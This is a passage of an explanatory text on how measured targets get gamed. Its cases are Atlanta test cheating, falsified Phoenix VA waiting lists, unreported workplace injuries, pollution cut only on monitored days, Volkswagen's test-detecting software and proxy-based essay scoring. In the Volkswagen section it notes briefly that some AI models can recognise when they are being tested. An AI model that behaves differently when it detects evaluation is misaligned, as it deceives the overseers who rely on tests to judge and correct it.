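A low score can help a child get extra teaching, because schools use scores to decide who needs it. Wilson and colleagues found that some Atlanta children could not get special educational help because their false scores were too high. Teachers had altered weaker pupils' answers more often, according to Atlanta magazine's *What has Atlanta Public Schools learned from the cheating scandal?*, so the pupils who most needed help were the most likely to lose it.

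The district commissioned a study of the damage, Sass, Apperson and Bueno's *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes* (2015). According to Tagami (2015), it identified 7,064 pupils whose answers had probably been altered and found that they lost between a quarter and a half of a middle-school pupil's normal annual gain in reading and English.

The same researchers published a fuller analysis, *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?* (Apperson, Bueno and Sass, 2016). It does not name the district, but the district's history matches Atlanta's. The researchers assumed that someone had altered a pupil's 2009 answers if the sheet had more wrong-to-right erasures than 95% of sheets in 2013, when cheating seemed to have stopped. In mathematics that meant six or more erasures. To compare pupils of similar ability, they used an earlier national test that did not count towards any rating,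 and discarded results that looked tampered with.

In reading and English, the affected pupils did persistently worse than expected. The loss was at least as large as the loss from having a first-year teacher instead of one with five or more years' experience. In mathematics, the loss faded after a year. Reduced access to remedial help seems to explain part of the loss. There was some evidence that pupils affected in middle school were more likely to drop out of high school, but little or no evidence of an effect on attendance or behaviour. These estimates may be too low because erasures do not reveal answers that a teacher gave aloud, so some pupils in the comparison group may also have had false scores.

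Honest teachers also suffer when they take over pupils with inflated scores. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that a district may penalise or even fire them when scores fall back to normal. Cheating had added about 16.2 points to reading scores in the most suspicious classes in the Chicago retest, and an average class gained 14.3 in a year. If an honest teacher took over those pupils the next year and taught them as much as an average class learns, their scores would still fall by about 2 points.

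Michael Milstead, an Atlanta middle-school principal, noticed that pupils were arriving with high scores although many were several grades behind. When he raised this at a meeting of principals in May 2008, a district executive berated him. She later told him that the district no longer needed him, and he resigned.

### Waiting lists in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. It wanted them to see patients within 14 days, and wrote this goal into employees' performance contracts. The wait did not run from the day a veteran asked for an appointment:

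recorded wait = date of appointment − date on which the patient wished to be seen

The clerk who booked the appointment entered both the date the veteran wanted and the date of the appointment. Suppose a veteran called on 1 March, hoping to be seen at once, and the first free appointment was on 10 June. If the clerk entered 10 June as the date the veteran wanted, the recorded wait was zero days instead of 101.

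After a retired doctor and a serving one made allegations about the VA's Phoenix hospital system, the department's inspector general published two reports in 2014. The interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths*, came out in May, and the final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices*, in August. Of 79 staff involved in scheduling, 30 told the inspectors that they had entered wrong dates that produced false zero-day waits. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or had been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date.

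For the interim report, the inspectors worked out the real waits of 226 veterans for a first primary care appointment. Nonprofit Quarterly quotes the results:

| | Reported by Phoenix | Found by the inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Waited more than 14 days | 43% | about 84% |

These veterans had at least been seen. About 1,400 others were on the official electronic waiting list in April 2014, and the inspectors found more than 3,500 who were waiting but were not on it. Many were on unofficial lists, including printouts that clerks kept in their desks for days or weeks. Veterans whose names were only on a printout might never get an appointment, and no figure included their wait.

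The best-known allegation was that 40 veterans had died while waiting. The whistleblower who made it gave the inspectors no list of names. The inspectors found 40 patients who had died while on the official waiting list between April 2013 and April 2014, but the wait did not necessarily cause their deaths. Some of those waiting for a primary care doctor, for example, were already seeing specialists.

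The inspectors therefore examined the records of 3,409 patients, including those 40. They found 28 with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. Another 17 had received poor care for reasons unrelated to delay, and 14 of those had died. The VA Office of Inspector General concluded that it could not "conclusively assert" that the lack of timely, good care had caused the deaths. The allegation that delays killed patients is therefore unproven, but the hospital is not cleared, because delays did harm patients' care.

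By August 2014 the inspectors had opened investigations at 93 VA sites and confirmed that manipulation of waiting times was widespread. Eric Shinseki, the head of the department, had resigned two days after the interim report, according to HMP Global Learning Network, and his acting successor removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts.

### Who kept the record, and who checked it

In both Atlanta and Phoenix, the organisation being judged kept the records used to judge it. Those records also determined who got help, so falsifying them did more harm than a misleading statistic would have done. Altered answer sheets made it appear that children who needed help could already read, and leaving patients' names off the list made it appear that nobody was waiting. The people harmed had no way of knowing that the records were wrong.

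Outsiders could detect the fraud in Atlanta more easily than the one in Phoenix. Atlanta's teachers left erasures on answer sheets that went to an outside company, which could compare them with those of every other school in Georgia. A false date leaves no such mark, because a falsified zero-day wait looks the same in the records as a real one. The Phoenix inspectors had to interview clerks, go through more than a million emails, and work out for samples of appointments when each patient had first wanted care.

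People inside both organisations had known for years. The VA's regional office reported in 2012 and again in 2013 that Phoenix was breaking the scheduling rules. In Atlanta, an inquiry had concluded that staff at Parks cheated on a writing test in 2006, but the district took no action against the principal, and Hall praised him. In the principal's first year, the share of eighth-graders who met the state standard in mathematics had risen from 24% to 86%.

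The remedies differed too. Georgia put outside monitors in some of the schools, and later erasure checks from 2011 to 2013 found almost nothing unusual. The VA dropped the 14-day goal from contracts, which removed a reason to falsify waits but did not by itself change who entered the dates.

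## Workplace injury rates and unreported injuries

A workplace injury may stay hidden if nobody records it, whereas the clerks in Phoenix had to enter false dates to hide long waits. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires most employers with more than ten workers to log every *recordable injury*, meaning a work injury or illness that leads to time off, restricted duties, a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness, or medical treatment beyond first aid.

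### The injury rate and chance

Employers turn the log into a rate:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

A hundred people who work 40 hours a week for 50 weeks work 200,000 hours, so the rate is the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers. A site with 100 full-time workers and four recordable injuries has a rate of 4.0. If two of the injuries are missing from the log, the rate is 2.0. The private-industry average in 2025 was 2.3, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), so hiding two injuries would move this site from well above the average to just below it.

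A low injury rate benefits an employer financially. OSHA uses injury records to choose which sites to inspect, many insurers use them to set premiums, and some companies ask for a contractor's rate before signing a contract.

At small sites the rate also varies a lot by chance. The table assumes that each site is exactly as dangerous as the 2025 average and that one injury does not make another more likely.

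| Full-time workers | Injuries expected in a year | Rate if one worker is injured | Chance of a year with no injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.46 | 5.0 | 63% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 0.1 | almost none |

The site with 100 workers will have no injuries in one year out of ten and four or more in one year out of five, although its safety never changes. If a manager there hid two of four injuries, the reported figure would be one that often occurs by chance. A site with 20 workers would win a prize for an injury-free year about five years in eight by chance alone. A single year's rate is a useful measure of safety only at the largest site, and even there it would range between about 1.4 and 3.2.

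### How an injury stays off the log

A worker has to report an injury before it can be counted. Suppose a crew gets a bonus if it goes 100 days without an injury, and one member sprains his wrist on day 95. If he reports it, everyone loses the bonus. He can instead wrap the wrist and say nothing, or see his own doctor and let his private health insurance pay.

Even when a worker reports an injury, the treatment affects whether it goes on the employer's injury log. Under OSHA's rules, closing a cut with stitches is medical treatment, which must be logged, but closing it with adhesive strips is first aid, which on its own need not be. A clinic that wants to please the employer can use the strips where stitches would be better. In a survey for a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, more than a third of occupational health practitioners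 said that employers or workers had pressed them to give too little treatment to keep an injury off the log.

Finally, someone at the company has to decide whether the injury is recordable. A manager can blame a bad back on gardening or say a sprain needed only first aid. Managers also make honest mistakes. When the statistics bureau interviewed employers, many were unsure who should log an injury to a contract worker.

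Pransky and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, surveyed workers who did similar jobs at three industrial plants. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% said such a problem had made them lose working time or go on restricted duties. If the workers were right about the cause, most of those cases should have been on the injury log. Some workers didn't report problems because they feared reprisals or losing their usual job, while others thought pain was a normal part of work or of getting older. Managers wanted to reach a goal of no reported injuries, and some misunderstood the reporting rules. Pransky and colleagues thought the companies' safety incentives had indirectly discouraged reporting, but the study had no similar plants without incentives for comparison.

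### Discipline and prizes among carpenters

For *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (2013), Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues gave an anonymous questionnaire to 1,020 apprentices at union training schools in and around St Louis and Chicago. The apprentices worked for many different employers, so the researchers could compare workplaces. Fewer than half said that people on their current site reported injuries always or most of the time, and 31% said rarely or never.

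Discipline made the largest difference in reporting. Where employers punished injured workers or threatened to, 24% of apprentices said people usually reported injuries, compared with 48% elsewhere. Only 70 of the apprentices who answered worked for such employers, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Apprentices whose employers gave individuals prizes for not getting hurt were slightly more likely to say that people usually reported injuries (56%, compared with 45% of other apprentices). Critics of prizes would expect the opposite. Employers who give prizes may also run better organised sites, and the survey could not separate the effects of the two. Lipscomb and colleagues warn that their results are associations and do not show that the programmes had no effect.

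The apprentices disagreed about prizes. One wrote that prizes were the only thing he had seen work, while another described workers hiding injuries after being told, "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." Many more wrote about speed and losing their jobs. Fifteen percent knew of colleagues who had used private health insurance for a work injury. When asked why, 64% of this group said that employers looked badly on people who filed claims or might lay them off, 37% mentioned discipline or lost prizes, and 31% said doing so helped the employer keep premiums low.

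### The case for incentives

GAO returned to the subject in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), which surveyed a representative sample of American manufacturing sites. It estimated that 22% of sites rewarded workers for low injury rates, rising to 45% of sites with 250 or more workers. Among manufacturers whose customers had asked for their injury rates, 38% had such rewards, compared with 13% of contractors whose customers had not asked. A larger share of manufacturers, 69%, had a system of penalties for unsafe behaviour. Some of these penalties, such as a warning for not wearing goggles, may not affect injury reporting.

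Employers argue that rewards prevent injuries by making people more careful. Insurers similarly charge more to companies with bad injury records, to give those companies a financial reason to make their workplaces safer. GAO found six studies of incentives, three of which reported that injuries fell. But these three measured recorded injuries, which also fall when workers report fewer of the injuries they have. Two of the three also combined rewards for low injury rates with rewards for safe behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard. The third examined the two kinds of reward separately and found that recorded injuries fell only with rewards for behaviour.

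The evidence that prizes cause people to hide injuries is weak too. Only two of the six studies looked at reporting, and neither found an effect. One asked nurses how often colleagues reported injuries, and the nurses' impressions may have been wrong. Most of the case against prizes came from GAO's interviews with more than 50 experts and officials. Several of them thought that workers would not report injuries that were minor or easy to hide, especially if a whole team could lose the prize. Researchers can rarely test this, because they would need workers' medical records to find the injuries that nobody reported.

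Lipscomb and colleagues describe a university building project in Colorado that gives employers a better argument. The project rewarded workers and supervisors for having few injuries, but also penalised people who failed to report them and removed hazards where possible. The site recorded many minor injuries and very few serious ones. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, so this pattern suggests that people were reporting honestly and that the site really was safer. The pattern cannot show how much the rewards contributed.

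### Estimates of the national undercount

The national injury figures come from a yearly survey in which the statistics bureau asks a sample of employers for the data in their injury logs. Researchers estimate how many injuries the survey misses by comparing it with records of workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured workers' medical bills and part of their lost wages.

They use a method that biologists developed for counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, and later catches a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably took about half the fish in the lake. For injuries, the two sets of records take the place of the two catches:

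estimated total = (cases in survey × cases in compensation records) / cases in both

In *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, Boden and Ozonoff (2008) applied this method to injuries in six states from 1998 to 2001 that had kept people off work long enough to qualify for payments. In Washington State, the survey accounted for 110,312 cases and the compensation system for 200,254, with 104,664 in both. This gives an estimated total of about 211,000 cases, of which the survey captured 52%. After adjusting for factors such as injury type and employer size, they estimated the survey's share at 55% in Washington. Across the six states, the adjusted share ranged from 51% in New Mexico to 76% in West Virginia. They also cite a Michigan study that used the same method and estimated the share at 32%.

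The method assumes that being in one set of records does not make an injury more likely to be in the other. This is doubtful, because an injury that a worker never mentions will usually be missing from both. If the odds of a case reaching the compensation system are five times as high when it is in the survey, the estimated share of injuries that the survey captures drops to between 37% and 71%.

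According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, some researchers have estimated that the bureau's injury survey misses anywhere from 20% to 70% of cases, while others have concluded that it misses few. The bureau gives reasons why studies that match survey cases to workers' compensation claims may exaggerate the undercount. These studies compare only cases with enough time off work, in some instances no more than about a quarter of those in the survey. The survey and the compensation system also have different rules. A worker who cuts a finger making his own lunch may be entitled to compensation in some states, but his employer does not have to log the injury. A worker may also be compensated for permanent damage without missing any days of work, and the survey can then include the injury without the details that researchers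 need to match it.

The bureau's own research did not settle the size of the undercount. *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters* (Gelman, 2026), by a workers' compensation lawyer, cites a more recent bureau figure that the survey contains about 70% of the Washington claims that belong in it. That is higher than the 52% in Boden and Ozonoff's data, though the two studies may have counted different kinds of claim. A substantial undercount seems likely, but much of it may not come from gaming. Employers often give the log, as a minor task, to someone who has never studied the rules, and some injuries come to light only after the employer has returned the survey.

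American employers reported 2.4 million injuries and illnesses in 2025, the fewest since the current series began in 2003. If the survey behind these figures misses the same share of cases every year, the downward trend is still real. About half of the fall from 2024 was in respiratory illnesses, which had risen sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic, so that half is weak evidence that workplaces became safer.

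### OSHA's rules on incentives

OSHA exempts some employers with good safety systems and low injury rates from routine inspections. In 2011 it barred companies in its main exemption program from rewarding workers for low injury rates. One regional office estimated that almost a fifth of participants in its region were breaking the new policy.

OSHA followed with a wider rule, *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2016), which prohibited employers from retaliating against workers who report injuries. In explaining the rule, OSHA warned that careless incentive programmes could discourage reporting "without improving workplace safety", as quoted by the legal news service JD Supra. Eight industry groups sued, arguing that OSHA was unlawfully restricting incentives and drug tests after accidents. A federal court in Texas refused to block enforcement from starting that December,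 according to Safety+Health's *Dec. 1 enforcement deadline for recordkeeping anti-retaliation provisions remains on track*.

In October 2018 OSHA changed its interpretation of the rule but not the wording. AIHA's *OSHA Clarifies Its Position on Incentive Programs and Drug Testing* (2018) explains that an employer who withholds a prize now breaks the rule only if it does so to penalise someone for reporting an injury. The employer may cancel a crew's bonus after an injury, provided it also takes steps to keep workers willing to report, such as rewarding them for spotting hazards. A critic in the trade magazine ISHN objected, in *OSHA weakens workers protections against retaliation for reporting injuries*, that this would make the rule harder for inspectors to enforce. Inspectors must now show that the employer meant to punish someone, and employers do not usually put that motive in writing.

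The 2018 memorandum was still the only interpretation of the provision that OSHA listed in November 2025, and it appears to remain in force in 2026. OSHA also has trouble collecting the logs. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026), the Labor Department's inspector general repeated in November 2026 that an average of 59% of workplaces failed to submit their required yearly reports between 2016 and 2020. OSHA could not tell which workplaces had to report, so it could not remind those that had failed to report or penalise them effectively. In July 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the duty to log mental illnesses caused by work, as National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* reports. The duty to log physical injuries did not change.

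### The explosion at Texas City

Even a complete injury log can fail to show the worst danger at a site. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. According to GAO, the refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness.

The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in 2007 that operators restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through an old vent stack, formed a vapour cloud and caught fire. Those who died were in or near temporary office trailers close to the stack. Between 1994 and 2004 the same stack system had released dangerous vapour or caught fire at least eight times, but such incidents do not add to the injury rate if nobody is hurt.

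Engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and cuts, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside pipes and tanks. The Board found that managers had relied on the refinery's low personal injury rate, which gave them a false picture of process safety. It also blamed cost-cutting, worn equipment and pressure to keep up production.

At the Board's urging, BP had set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. The Baker panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. It also found that workers at Texas City feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions, so managers were losing warnings that the injury rate could not provide.

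Hypothetical figures show why the injury rate could not have revealed the danger. A refinery with 2,000 full-time workers and a rate of 1.0 injuries per 100 workers logs 20 injuries a year. If managers put off repairs, the chance of a major explosion might double from 2% to 4% a year. There would still be no explosion in about 96 years out of 100, and in those years the log would look the same as before. If the managers also ran a successful campaign against slips and falls, the rate would improve while the refinery became more dangerous, even if every injury was reported.

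The bonuses may not have caused the neglect at Texas City, since budget cuts alone could have delayed repairs. But the bonuses rewarded workers for a low injury rate, which could fall while the equipment got worse, as in the multitask model. The Board recommended that the industry develop separate measures of process safety. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that has refineries count leaks and other releases, including many that injure nobody. Companies may still have reason to miss some of their own leaks, but the count can rise before an accident kills anyone.

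## Pollution readings that depend on when and where monitors look

Pollution records have gaps, just as a refinery's injury log leaves out leaks that hurt nobody. A regulator cannot measure the air everywhere all the time or follow every car on the road, so it measures a sample, such as certain days, certain places or a short drive in a laboratory. A polluter who knows the sample in advance can cut emissions only when and where they will be measured.

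Suppose a monitor runs one day in six, and a town cuts its pollution by 12% on those days only. The recorded average falls by 12%, but the true average falls by 2%. In general, if a monitor runs for a fraction m of the time, cutting pollution by r only while it is running lowers the recorded average by r and the true average by m × r.

### Monitored and unmonitored days in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, dust and exhaust. If a county breaches them, its factories face stricter rules and the federal government can withhold money for highways. Many monitoring stations collect the particles on filters, which staff have to fetch and analyse. To save money, the EPA let many stations run only one day in six, which cost about $21,000 a year per station instead of $41,000. The EPA published the monitoring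 dates before each year began.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) tested whether the air was dirtier on the five unmonitored days of each six-day cycle. The stations recorded nothing on those days, so he used satellite readings of how much sunlight the particles in the air blocked. The readings covered the areas around 1,193 stations in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Monitored days fall on each day of the week equally often, so the working week cannot explain a difference between monitored and unmonitored days.

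Pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another. The satellite took one reading each morning through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so it measured ground-level air only roughly. However, there is no obvious reason for its errors to follow the EPA's monitoring schedule.

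Zou also looked for the gap where nobody had a reason to game the schedule. He found none near stations that ran every day, or near more than 800 stations that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Near 490 stations that later closed, the gap was 2.1% while they were running. It disappeared after they closed because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to unmonitored ones.

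The gap in pollution between unmonitored and monitored days exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle readings in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the limit for the long-run average. There was no gap when recent readings were far below the limit. A gap of 7% could decide whether a county passed. If the level were 16 on unmonitored days and 7% lower on monitored days, the recorded average would be 14.9, within the limit, but the true average would be 15.8.

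Local governments see last month's readings, but factories usually don't. Local governments also issue air quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. That increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, too few to explain the whole gap. Some factories may also have cut back on monitored days. Large gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products. These factories pollute heavily but typically use only about 60% of their capacity, so they can easily move work to another day. Zou has no direct evidence that officials asked them to move it.

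Residents of counties that avoided a penalty in this way breathed slightly cleaner air one day in six, but missed the stricter controls that a breach would have brought. The official record could not show this harm because it contained no readings for the other days. Zou does not estimate how many counties avoided a penalty this way. At stations that ran one day in three, the average gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, so monitoring twice as often may remove much of the problem.

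Local officials can also choose which places to clean up. Zou cites earlier studies in which they improved the air mainly near monitors that had recorded a breach. Officials can also turn a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a monitor in Jersey City that officials were suspected of shutting down during a 2013 traffic jam. It collected 33% less data on days with pollution alerts. The researchers then examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. These patterns justify an investigation but do not prove intent, because equipment can also break down more often in bad conditions.

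### China's "blue-sky days"

Chinese cities reported their own air quality, so their officials could change the readings as well as the air. From 2000, major cities published a daily air pollution index, and the government called any day with an index of 100 or less a "blue-sky day", whatever the sky looked like. In the late 2000s, a yearly assessment of cities awarded up to 20 points for air quality:

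points = 20 × (share of blue-sky days − 30%) / 55%

A city received full marks if 85% of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. Between those levels, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. As with a school's pass mark, an improvement in a day's air quality earned nothing unless it moved the day across the blue-sky cut-off. Officials' promotion also depended partly on environmental results.

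Environmental consultant Steven Andrews found that Chengdu had 52 days just below the cut-off in 2007 and none just above it, according to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* found a break at the cut-off in the published index for 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009.

The index itself can create such a break, however. It converts the concentration of each pollutant into a score, and for some pollutants the conversion rate changes at 100. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, avoided this problem by obtaining the confidential concentrations behind the index for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They concentrated on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, which caused most of the days that missed the standard and whose conversion rate does not change at 100. For each city they estimated how common readings were just above and just below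 the limit, and calculated

θ = ln(frequency just above) − ln(frequency just below)

If nobody has altered the data, θ should be close to zero. If readings just below the limit are twice as common as those just above, θ is about −0.7.

In Ghanem and Zhang's main test, 61 of 111 cities had a statistically significant break in the direction that suggests manipulation. Chance alone would produce about six. They found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely kept a city from recording a blue-sky day.

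Cities sometimes closed factories or restricted driving to reach their yearly total, which temporarily cleaned the air. Ghanem and Zhang do not count this as manipulation. These measures would make readings below the limit more common, but they should not produce a sharp break exactly at the limit, because officials cannot control the wind. Suspicious readings were more likely on clear days with little wind, when pollution does not blow away but a good reading looks believable.

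The test cannot show whether officials invented figures or used a loophole. A daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of valid data, so a city could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment. The test would also miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were manipulated, or about 208 days over the decade.

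### Automated monitors and face masks

China later automated its monitoring, on different dates in different cities. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings just before and just after each switch. Air quality should not change abruptly on the day a new monitor starts, so a sudden jump suggests that the old readings were wrong. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the new readings are right, the old ones missed about a quarter of the pollution. Some of that gap may have come from faults in the old equipment rather than falsification.

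After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches are a good predictor of purchases. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that people had been protecting themselves too little because they had poor information. Because the official record was wrong, city residents breathed dirty air on days when they might otherwise have worn a mask or stayed indoors.

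Monitoring can also reduce pollution itself. *Informed Enforcement* found that when China introduced air pollution monitors, officials took more action against local polluters and chose their targets better, and pollution fell.

Automated monitoring can still be gamed, because somebody has to run the equipment. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, examines Chinese cities that buy goods or services from the firms assigned to run their monitoring stations, a conflict of interest like the one among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The paper reports a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signs such a contract. A reform led to more of these purchases under officials young enough to be promoted, but not under those aged 58 or over, which fits the idea that officials were buying better readings to help their careers.

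### Volkswagen's laboratory test

Carmakers cannot sell a new model in the United States until it passes an emissions test. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a set pattern of speeds, so that regulators can compare cars under the same conditions. These fixed conditions also make the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during testing, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested.

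Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. They measured nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and fine particles. The legal limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre. Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, identify two of the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta and Passat.

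| Car | Laboratory result (g/km) | Road result |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car | not tested | within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

The Jetta emitted about half the legal limit in the laboratory and roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road. Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for faults and found none. Cold starts could not explain the gap either, because they usually raise emissions and only the laboratory test included one.

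A road test can also miss the problem if it covers too few conditions. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit. But they stayed within the limit on flat stretches of highway with cruise control on, so a researcher who had tested the car only in those conditions would have found nothing wrong.

The road tests did not reveal the software, and Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars. Volkswagen recalled cars in December 2014, but the excess emissions continued. Volkswagen admitted using the software only after federal and Californian regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. According to EPA, about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, and some emitted up to 40 times the limit. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion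 criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

### The health costs of the excess emissions

Nobody can identify the people killed by the extra pollution, so researchers have to estimate how many died. Barrett and colleagues combined the road measurements with the number of cars sold and how far they had probably travelled. They then modelled how the gases spread and turned into fine particles and ozone, and applied earlier estimates of how these affect death rates. They estimated that excess emissions from 482,000 cars between 2008 and 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States (95% confidence interval 10 to 150), at a social cost of about $450 million. They also estimated that fixing all the cars by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 further deaths.

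The estimated toll in Europe was much higher. Corporations and Health Watch's *Public health impact of excess nitrous oxides emissions* reports an estimate that excess emissions from Volkswagen cars in Germany would cause 1,200 early deaths across Europe.

Counting deaths leaves out illness. In *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, Alexander and Schwandt (2022) used the spread of the cars across the United States as a natural experiment, since people had bought them as "clean diesel" without knowing how much they polluted. In the working-paper version, they estimate that a 10% increase in car exhaust caused by the cheating raised the rate of low birth weight by 1.9% and the rate of acute asthma attacks among children by 8%.

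These costs fell on anyone who breathed the exhaust, including children whose parents had never bought a Volkswagen. The certification record could not show the harm because it contained only laboratory results, which were real measurements of cars running with their emission controls fully on. In September 2015, EPA announced that it would add checks for such software to its testing programme.

### The 2026 ruling on other carmakers

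A car can pollute more on the road than in the laboratory without breaking the law. In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on 20 sample diesel vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and the Peugeot-Citroën group, in litigation covering roughly 1.6 million claims. The claimants argued that emissions should barely differ between test and non-test conditions. According to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026), the judge rejected this argument and required proof that a device had an intentional or impermissible purpose of making the car behave differently when it detected the test.

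The court found no such device in the Ford, Renault or Nissan vehicles, but it found a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars and a fuel injection setting in some Peugeot-Citroën ones that broke the rules. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports that the judge thought the Mercedes device had not made the emissions controls less effective. The claimants' lawyers said the court had interpreted the law much more narrowly than courts elsewhere in Europe, and that they were considering an appeal. If the ruling stands, claimants in England will have to prove why a large gap between laboratory and road emissions exists, as well as showing that it does. The cause is harder to establish with a portable instrument than the gap itself.

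## Essay scoring by counted features

Software that grades essays applies fixed rules, so a writer who learns them can write for the rules instead of for a reader, just as Volkswagen could tune its cars for a laboratory test that never changed. Before language models, much of this software counted features of the text, such as errors, long words and paragraphs, and added up the counts.

### Page's thirty proxies

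Ellis Page, of the University of Connecticut, began trying to grade school essays by computer in December 1964. He coined the word *trin* for an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice, and *prox* for something a computer can measure that tends to go with a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. The usual terms today are construct and proxy.

Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes the first trial. At least four teachers independently judged 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12, and a computer measured 30 proxies in each essay. Average word length had a correlation of 0.51 with the teachers' judgements, the number of commas 0.34, essay length 0.32 and spelling errors −0.21. Page then used multiple regression to find the weights that made a sum of all 30 proxies predict the teachers' judgements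 as closely as possible. The weighted sum had a correlation of 0.71 with those judgements.

For a stricter test, he took the weights from one set of 138 essays and used them to grade 138 essays by other pupils. Four human judges also graded the second set. With the computer counted as a fifth judge, the correlation between any two judges was between 0.44 and 0.61, and these figures did not distinguish the computer from the humans.

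Page aimed to match human grades, and by that standard he succeeded. But he acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order. A pupil could have shuffled the words in every sentence and changed few of the 30 counts.

### How e-rater turned counts into a score

Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. It has used its own grading program, e-rater, since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes how the second version worked.

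The program first computed a small set of *features*, which are measurable properties of a text used in scoring. It looked for likely errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style, partly by finding pairs of neighbouring words that are much rarer in edited text than expected, and divided the number of errors by the number of words. It also measured the average length of the words and how rare they were. It then split the essay into discourse units, such as an introduction, a main point or a conclusion. The "organisation" feature compared these units with those of a standard five-paragraph essay, and the "development" feature was the average length of the essay's units.

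Two more features compared the essay's vocabulary with that of human-graded essays on the same topic. They carried only 15% of the weight on average. The GRE used a generic model that left them out, according to *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014).

The program then put every feature on a common scale, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. The weights usually came from a linear regression on essays that human graders had scored. Organisation and development generally had the largest weights. Multiplying the number of units (organisation) by their average length (development) gives the length of the essay, so an essay that did well on both was usually long.

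### A model with three features

An invented model shows what this kind of scoring rewards. Suppose that a regression on human grades, on a scale from 1 to 6, has produced the formula

score = −1 + 0.8 × (letters per word) + 0.4 × (hundreds of words) − 0.3 × (errors per 100 words)

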